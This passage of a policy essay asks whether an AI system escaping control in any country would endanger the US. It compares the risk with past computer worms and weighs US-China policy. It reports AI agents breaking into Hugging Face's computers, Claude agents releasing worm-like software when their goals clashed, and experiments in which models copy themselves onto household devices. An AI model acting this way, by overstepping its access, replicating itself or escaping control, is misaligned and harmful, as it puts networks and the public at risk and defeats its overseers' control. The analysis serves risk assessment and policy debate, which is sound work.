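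Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel in AI, and investigators can count them to some extent. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a translation service or an escaped agent, and an inspector cannot read a model's aims from its weights. The Federation of American Scientists describes older dangers such as nuclear weapons as comparatively well understood and "physically bounded", and says that AI complicates this. It uses pandemics and computer worms as real-world parallels to a rapid loss of AI control.

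The argument draws on a long debate from the nuclear industry about whether organisations can run dangerous machines safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after Three Mile Island, argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and fail faster than operators can respond. Other researchers studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that disciplined organisations could run such systems with very few accidents. These organisations did so by looking for small signs of trouble, learning from near misses and letting the people closest to a problem stop the work.

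OpenAI had small warning signs in May and June 2026, and had staff on call who could have stopped the test. *Converging Risks* doubts that AI companies can easily copy the nuclear industry's habits, because their systems act faster, are harder to understand and run in many organisations at once. Competition also discourages anyone from stopping. Nuclear operators had decades to learn on machines that changed slowly, and it still took the Three Mile Island accident to make them start.

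## The comparison with computer worms

Unlike a melted reactor, a computer worm makes copies of itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that can spread from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one separately. A computer virus, in the strict sense, hides in a file or program and spreads when somebody opens it. Some early worms also relied on people to open email attachments, but the fastest ones spread without anyone's help.

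### From Morris to NotPetya

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and apparently meant no damage. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* recounts how the program exploited flaws in common Unix software, spread to thousands of machines and disrupted work for days.

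Morris had tried to prevent copies from piling up on the same machine. A new copy usually checked for an existing one, but one time in seven it stayed regardless, so that administrators couldn't keep the worm out with a false reply. That was far too often, and the copies multiplied until many machines could do nothing but run them. A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so disrupted that the message took more than a day to get through. Morris had lost control of his program, and most of the victims were in his own country.

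In August 2002, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, warned that attackers could quickly take over vast numbers of internet computers. A worm called Slammer proved them right the following January. It was 376 bytes long, about as much text as three or four sentences. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it doubled in size every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* gives an estimated total of 75,000 machines. At the initial rate, a single infection would have reached that number in

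log₂(75,000) × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

The actual spread took longer because the worm's own traffic clogged the network. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, concludes that people could not respond effectively at that speed. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. It also disabled a safety display for almost five hours at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where workers had found the corroded reactor lid a year earlier. The reactor was still shut down. Nobody has identified Slammer's author.

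Stuxnet had a single target, the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted building it. A security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010. By late September, the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet on its network. The builders had failed to confine the worm to its target, but it did little damage elsewhere because they had designed it to do almost nothing to computers that lacked a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

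The two major computer worms of 2017 both used EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a flaw it found in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and within two months other governments had put it into worms.

WannaCry, which appeared in May, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The victims also included Russia's interior ministry, Chinese universities and the American delivery company FedEx.

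Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, then found WannaCry's off switch, partly by luck. Before encrypting a computer's files, the worm checked whether a gibberish web address led to a live page, and stopped if it did. Hutchins registered the address for about ten dollars. His employer, Kryptos Logic, says this directly prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, though the company has an interest in a high figure. Halstead and Righetti think the worm cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. They also mention Hutchins's theory, based on mistakes in the code, that WannaCry escaped before its makers were ready to release it, which would make it partly a laboratory accident.

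In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid a worm called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software used mainly in Ukraine. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, and one Ukrainian official said the worm wiped a tenth of the country's computers. But many foreign companies had Ukrainian offices. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there to its worldwide network. NotPetya also hit the American drug company Merck and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

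Halstead and Righetti put the total cost at about $10 billion, although their methods give estimates from $2.6 billion to $17 billion. The most careful study they found put the direct losses of eight companies outside Ukraine at $1.8 billion. Customers further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. A country can therefore suffer from a worm that infects few of its own computers.

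### Shared software and shared weaknesses

Worms are the closest of the three comparisons because an uncontrolled AI system would travel over the same networks and get into computers in much the same ways, through software flaws, weak passwords and updates that people trust. OpenAI's agents used software flaws and stolen credentials to get into computers at Hugging Face. Defenders would also use many of the same measures, such as disconnecting machines and changing passwords.

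Distance offers little protection on this route because people everywhere use the same programs, so a flaw in Windows exposes computers in the United States and China alike. More than two-fifths of the machines that Slammer infected were in the United States because so many computers there ran the vulnerable Microsoft software. A country that depends heavily on computers has more to lose from a shared flaw, whoever finds it.

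Local software can limit the damage. NotPetya hit Ukraine hardest partly because it spread through Ukrainian tax software, which businesses elsewhere had little use for. A country that wrote all its own programs would be safer from foreign worms, but it would have to find and fix all the flaws itself. No large economy comes close to writing all its own software, and American and Chinese companies build on much of the same open-source code.

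When countries use the same software, the same repair works for all of them. Microsoft had published a fix for the EternalBlue flaw in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, and anyone with a supported version of Windows could install it, but many victims had not. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only after discovering that someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Keeping the flaw secret preserved a way into foreign computers but left American ones exposed, and FedEx and Merck were among the companies harmed.

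Computer worms have affected the countries they came from. Morris's program disrupted American universities, Stuxnet reached Chevron, and NotPetya damaged Russian companies. Halstead and Righetti list such blowback as one reason governments rarely release destructive worms. The risk of blowback can restrain a government that is deciding whether to attack, but an accident involves no such decision.

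Most Stuxnet infections were in Iran and most NotPetya infections were in Ukraine because the people who released the worms chose those targets. These cases support the origin premise only if an uncontrolled AI system would have no preferred targets. A bias left over from its training would probably be much weaker than the deliberate targeting in Stuxnet.

### Where the comparison fails

All five worms spread because somebody wrote them to. AI developers are trying to keep their systems from spreading, so we can't use the history of worms to estimate how likely an AI system is to start copying itself. Only Morris's worm was clearly an experiment that went wrong. The other four look like misuse that went further than the attacker wanted, or at least further than the attacker could control.

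AI tests provide better but mixed evidence on this point. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that the models in the Fudan University study copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which is close to asking for the result. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

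A later Anthropic experiment is more troubling. Researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, so that no agent could succeed without undoing the others' work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents resorted to worm-like software because their goals clashed, even though their task was ordinary programming. Releasing such software is different from an agent copying its own weights, but an uncontrolled system could do a great deal of harm by writing and releasing a conventional worm.

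The comparison with worms overstates the danger to the United States because AI models are much larger. The Slammer worm could fit on almost any device, and it infected about 75,000 computers in ten minutes. A trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times larger and could not spread to that many office computers so quickly. Even a small AI model takes up gigabytes, so an internet provider could look for household devices that suddenly download that much data.

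The comparison with worms understates the danger because an AI agent can adapt. WannaCry spread through one flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and a machine with the fix couldn't be infected that way. An AI agent that fails with one method can try another, read about flaws discovered since its training, or look for new ones. It might also notice something like WannaCry's off switch and remove it.

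None of the worms came close to causing a national catastrophe. Major worms have also become rarer. Of the 17 that Halstead and Righetti list between 1998 and 2023, 13 appeared before 2005, and people with modest skills wrote many of those. Microsoft then began releasing regular security updates and made them easier to accept, which raised the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. Attackers still write worms, but they usually need to exploit more serious software flaws for the worms to spread far.

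Part of this survival was luck. Maersk lost nearly all the servers that kept track of its users and their permissions, and could rebuild quickly because one in Ghana had been offline during a power cut. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, with modest changes to their code, could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. That would be a disaster for many companies, but it is only about 0.3% of what the American economy now produces in a year, and the damage would have been spread across the world. Worms therefore support the claim that Americans could suffer serious harm, but not the strong version's claim that any such event would be a catastrophe.

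### Worms that use AI

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by CleverHans, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a worm that carries an AI model with it. The group released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, office computers and smart devices. On average, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm found 31.3 flaws, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It reached as many as seven generations.

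The worm worked out its attacks for each machine as it went. It exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings. Fixing a flaw usually involves announcing it, and those announcements could now help a worm as well as the people trying to stop it.

The Toronto worm also partly got around the hardware problem. It ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single chip, and infected machines without a suitable chip could use the model on infected machines that had one. No AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model, whereas a company can cut off malicious software that depends on its online model. In November 2025, for example, Google reported an experimental program that prompted its Gemini model to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection. Google could disable the accounts involved.

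The network was deliberately vulnerable, the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy, and nobody was defending the machines as a company would. The title of Page's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) is too pessimistic, because fixing flaws, isolating machines, dividing up networks and cancelling stolen passwords would all still block the worm's path. Defenders would just have to do more of these things at once, since a worm blocked on one path might take another.

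In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman's team at Anthropic (2026) asked whether models could spread among much cheaper household devices, such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. According to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five attempts.

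These tests left out some of the difficulty. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Cheap hardware is also slow. Fifteen television boxes together ran a model with about 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At that speed, an agent would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, a small amount for a difficult break-in.

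Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to double in number over days rather than seconds. If it doubled every three days, it would take about seven weeks to grow from one copy to 75,000. People had no time to react to Slammer, but seven weeks is enough to notice the traffic, warn device owners and block some of the routes. Removing every copy would be harder, because there would be no central computer to switch off and many owners would never learn that a device such as a television box was infected.

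Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told *Science and Technology Daily* that the long-term danger was real, but that AI worms were barely feasible for now and did not yet call for a serious response. He is probably right about today's household devices. But waiting is risky because millions of cheap devices rarely or never get security updates, and their makers will not replace them in a few months.

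The more immediate danger is that people will use AI to write better conventional worms. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of code that programmers around the world use. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought its makers had probably used an AI model to write part of it, but no AI directed the worm as it spread.

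Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to worms like this, which can't rewrite themselves, is finding flaws as powerful as the one behind EternalBlue. They asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if openly available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers overcome this obstacle within three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the group's median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups made their predictions before Claude Mythos appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

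These estimates concern misuse, but an uncontrolled agent would benefit from the same skill.

### The three comparisons and the four premises

Computer worms are the best evidence of how an uncontrolled AI system could reach the United States, but pandemics and nuclear accidents are better evidence that careful organisations can have accidents with things they meant to contain.

| Premise | Pandemics | Nuclear accidents | Computer worms |
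|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: a developer could lose control | Fair support, since laboratories regularly have leaks | Strong support from reactor accidents | Limited support, since people wrote worms to spread |
| Reach: the system could act far abroad | Strong support, but only for diseases that spread easily | Weak for reactors, strong for missiles | Strong support, by the same route |
| Origin: the country of origin gives no protection | Strong support | Reactors are evidence against it, missiles for it | Strong support, though attackers' aims affected who suffered most |
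| Defence: America could not dependably stop the harm | Mixed, since COVID-19 got through but people contained SARS | Strong for missiles, little evidence from reactors | Mixed, since worms outran defenders but the country recovered |

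## What policy follows from the argument

People who agree that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger Americans wherever it came from disagree about what the United States should do. Some want stricter safety rules for American developers, and others want an agreement with China. Some want America to win the race to superintelligence, so that the first one built is safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to sabotage projects that look too dangerous, and want that threat to keep everyone cautious. These policies conflict, because an all-out race leaves little time for safety tests, and a government preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres will find it hard to negotiate with Beijing about them.

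If a disaster could start in either America or China, that is a reason to reduce the risk in both. But this doesn't settle which policy is best, because people who accept it still disagree about how China would respond to each policy and how much speed America would lose by being careful.

### Safety rules at home

The most capable models are American, so for now rules for American developers would cover the most likely source of the worst accident. Congress can also pass those rules without China's consent.

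In 2026 the federal government took a small step in this direction. An executive order of 2 June asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank, says that lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days. It describes a wider shift towards improvised government control. OpenAI, for example, limited its first release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the government asked it to. But three days after the testing order, a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

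The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an internal research model, so testing before release would not have prevented it. Rules for that kind of accident would have to apply inside the company. They could require monitors on every large run of agents, a cap on outgoing data and a quick report when something goes wrong. Some of these precautions, such as switching on monitors that a company already has, take very little time.

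Even a compulsory 30-day test would shorten the American lead by only about a month, which is between a ninth and a quarter of it if the lead is four to nine months. A company can keep working on its next model while the government tests the last one, so each release comes a month late but the delays do not accumulate. A rule that halted training would shorten the lead much more, because the company would lose that time for every later model too.

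### Is American caution useless if China continues?

The usual objection to such rules is that China will carry on regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that opposes even compulsory tests for weapons-related abilities, because they might slow American companies and let China win. Someone who thinks a Chinese accident would harm Americans can add that American rules would not prevent one.

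The objection would be right if AI accidents were a pure weakest-link problem. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such problems in 1983 by imagining a circular island whose citizens each own a wedge of land and build their own stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes money. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a "best-shot" problem, in which only the greatest single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough.

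Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied the distinction to relations between countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country. In a weakest-link problem, a government has good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, and rich countries have a reason to pay for poorer countries to do their part.

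AI accidents differ from the sea wall because each careless country adds its own chance of disaster. Suppose that America and China each have a 10% chance of one over some period, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The table shows what happens when one or both of them change. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | American risk | Chinese risk | At least one disaster |
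|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only America becomes careful | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Both become careful | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| America becomes careful and China rushes | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| America becomes careful and China relaxes | 1% | 7% | 7.9% |

Here America removes more than two-fifths of the danger by acting alone, whereas on Hirshleifer's island it would gain nothing. The objection is still partly right, because American caution cannot bring the total risk below China's 10%. Chinese caution also becomes slightly more valuable once America is careful, cutting the total by 8.9 percentage points instead of 8.1.

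Learning how to keep AI systems under control is closer to a best-shot problem. If one company discovers a reliable method and publishes it, every other developer can use it. American companies therefore have a reason to share safety methods with Chinese competitors, even if they share nothing else.

The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of the sum, which is that the Chinese risk may depend on what America does. If American companies slowed down, a Chinese developer might see a chance to take the lead and drop its precautions. American caution would then make Americans less safe if it pushed the Chinese risk above about 18%, because

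1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 19%

It could also have the opposite effect. Chinese developers who no longer felt they were losing might take more time over safety.

Nobody knows which response is more likely, and it probably depends on the kind of caution. A monitor on OpenAI's test runs wouldn't give Moonshot an opening, but a two-year halt to American training might. The sum also counts every disaster as equally bad. If China took the lead, its accidents would involve the strongest systems, and American defenders would lose their head start. So the sum is a good answer to the claim that American caution is useless, but it doesn't show that every form of caution does more good than harm.

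### Racing to build a safe system first

Supporters of a race argue from the same danger. If somebody is going to build superintelligence and an accident anywhere threatens everyone, they would rather the most careful country built it first and used it to protect itself from systems built later. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

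This plan works only if the leader stays careful while racing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied whether it would in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from the University of Oxford. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

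A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams ends up choosing

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

When *μ* equals 1, two teams with total enmity both choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, both choose full safety. With five teams at that lower level of enmity, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

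The result changes when every team can see how capable the others are. The leader then chooses

*s* = lead / *e*, again up to 1

If the leading team were more careful than its lead allowed, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake it. In the example with two teams and total enmity, the lead averages one-third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%. That is worse than when the teams know nothing about who is ahead, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. The result suggests that US-China talks could do harm if they mainly told each side how close the other was. Talks about safety methods would not have this drawback.

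Under the second formula, a bigger lead allows more safety, which is a real argument for racing. But a race can also increase enmity, and if it doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader is no more careful than before.

The model leaves out a great deal, including any government that could impose a minimum level of safety. It assumes that precautions always slow development and that there is only one race, with one prize. It is good evidence that competition can make sensible people take risks that none of them wants, but it can't predict how large those risks would be in a real contest between America and China.

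### The Manhattan Trap

In their 2024 paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a national race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. Racing makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If it would, China's leaders can see that too, and they may attack before they lose. A system strong enough to overpower another country's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and racing would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if neither happened, a few people would hold enormous power, which would threaten American democracy.

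Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side's first choice is mutual restraint, but each would rather race than hold back alone. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one-half, so anything that makes a promise to hold back easier to believe can change what both countries do.

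But these values depend on what leaders believe about control. A president who trusts his engineers to control a superintelligence might value winning alone at 5. Racing would then be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has described beating China as what counts most in the AI race. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest for people who already think a hurried project would probably lose control.

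Denying China advanced chips could protect an American lead and limit how many developers could cause the worst kind of accident. However, Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

### Threatening to disable dangerous projects

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would not wait to learn whether America would dominate it or lose control of the AI. Either result would threaten China's survival, so China would try to disable the project first, and America would do the same to a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists by default.

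Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a human. They think a full-speed attempt with today's safeguards would probably end in a loss of control. Officials who feared defeat might accept a risk of 10% or more. That is over 30,000 times the limit that, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million.

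The threats would follow a ladder:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centres or their power plants by computer.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten other targets or move to wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder public, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals leave ordinary AI services alone. In future, an AI inspector might read the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. They advise against burying data centres for protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could still sabotage the work or recruit insiders.

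Unlike safety rules at home, this policy gives a government a way to act against a foreign project that ignores its warnings. The threat of such action might also persuade a rival to accept inspectors.

But a threat can deter only a choice someone makes knowingly. The July attack grew out of a hacking test, which few people would have called a bid for dominance, and a Chinese intelligence agency could hardly have noticed it before OpenAI did. Even a deliberate recursion would be far harder to recognise than a missile launch, because from outside it might look much like ordinary research.

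Sabotage might also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. An attack that damaged a data centre's monitors but left its agents running would make a loss of control more likely. Destroying the servers would not help if copies of the weights were elsewhere. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful against a large, visible project whose leaders know they are taking a risk, and much less so against carelessness.

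### An agreement that both sides might keep

In the joint-risk calculation, only Chinese caution can remove the 10% that remains after America has done everything it can. This is the main argument for an agreement, and it also applies to China because Chinese officials fear American systems. Proposals range from Beall's "narrow dialogue" to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary.

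The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank with a long record of scepticism about arms control, expects Beijing to cheat. This fear has good precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues object similarly to a voluntary pause. Armed forces want hacking and autonomous operation, the abilities that would trigger the pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think a treaty without verification would be toothless.

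How much cheating matters depends on what the countries agree to do. If China promises to warn America about accidents and then stays silent, America is roughly where it would have been without the promise, provided it hasn't neglected its own defences. If both countries promise to stop training more capable models and only America stops, China can take the lead. Expecting cheating is therefore a strong reason to reject limits that nobody can check, but a fairly weak reason to reject exchanges of warnings or safety methods.

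Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government would have no reason to cheat if any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, including the cheaters. But a government that thought the danger exaggerated, or trusted its own engineers to avoid it, would still be tempted.

### What the two governments did in 2026

So far Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk and to set up a way to warn each other. They began in a hostile atmosphere. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

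Specialists disagreed about what the visit achieved. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the two leaders had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina project, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

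Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue between the United States and China on 21 July. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack the same day, so its admission almost certainly did not prompt the plan. Economic officials from the two countries met in New York before the September summit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

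Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability. It said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement used "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

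The announcement put no limits on what either country's developers may build. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a New York speech on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Trump had said in September that he was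 reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted that it had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

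Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he urged the United States and China to address AI security risks together. But he wasn't asking anyone to slow down, and in Shenzhen he also described AI as an engine of growth and encouraged other governments to use it to upgrade their industries.

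The two positions are partly compatible, because Trump rejected binding rules and a warning channel could be voluntary. But for now his position rules out a common safety standard that would reduce the risk in both countries.

### Does the incident channel work?

There is no public sign that either government has used the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development.

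It is also unclear what would trigger an alert, and the July attack shows how important this is. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent spoke in November of "serious incidents", which leaves open which incidents would count.

- If governments had to report only harm in the other country, the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted, because both companies are American.
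- If they had to report any break-in by a developer's agents, an alert could have gone out on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. That was a week after the intrusion had ended.
- If they had to report early signs, such as test agents reaching the internet, Washington could have warned Beijing in late May. But models misbehave in tests so often that a rule this broad might produce hundreds of trivial alerts.

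The second rule seems the most workable, with an added requirement to report missing model weights immediately. It would still depend on companies telling their own government, which the state laws on frontier AI would not have required in July. Domestic reporting rules would therefore make the agreement with China more useful, without requiring Trump to accept any global regulation.

The published terms also contain no deadline and no duty to warn, unlike the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A government that feared embarrassment could decide that an incident was not serious. If it did send a warning, the developer's logs would make the message easier to believe.

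A working channel could keep Washington from mistaking a runaway Chinese AI agent for an attack, and could give defenders a few extra hours or days. It would do little to make an accident less likely. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might do more, if companies changed their practices as a result.

Chatham House (2026) argued in a March report that the economics and politics of AI make international coordination close to impossible at present. It advised governments and companies to prepare for a crisis and plan how to use it to reach agreement afterwards, as governments did with the nuclear convention after Chernobyl. Having a draft agreement ready is sensible, but a plan that relies on learning from the first disaster works only if people can recover from it.

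In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposed a more active course, in which Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global guardrails against a loss of control. It acknowledged that this would need the support of both the United States and China.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Chinese state media have called American warnings about AI a Cold War tactic. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators also claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

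The danger of losing control of AI can be real even if some of the people who talk about it also want an advantage over China. American officials do want to stay ahead, so Chinese readers have some reason to be suspicious. But that ambition doesn't explain why China's own national standards committee warns of systems that might escape human control, or why Xi asked for coordination on the subject in Shenzhen.

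Western critics have a similar worry about companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published in September 2026, urges readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, accepts that a reckoning with the dangers of AI is necessary but warns about what the current account of them could lead to. Expensive safety rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors, and a government that relies on a few developers for advice may write rules that suit them.

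Anthropic has said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes that statement and argues that the company has, if anything, understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. A company that wanted only to grow as fast as possible would have little reason to make that statement, but a slowdown that preserved the current ranking of AI companies would suit the leaders.

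A proposal's content is better evidence than its supporters' motives. A duty to monitor internal agents and report break-ins would fall most heavily on the few companies that run tens of thousands of agents, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on open-weight models would fall mainly on their competitors, many of them Chinese. The danger of thousands of careless operators might still justify a ban, but legislators should ask for more evidence when a company recommending a rule would gain from it.
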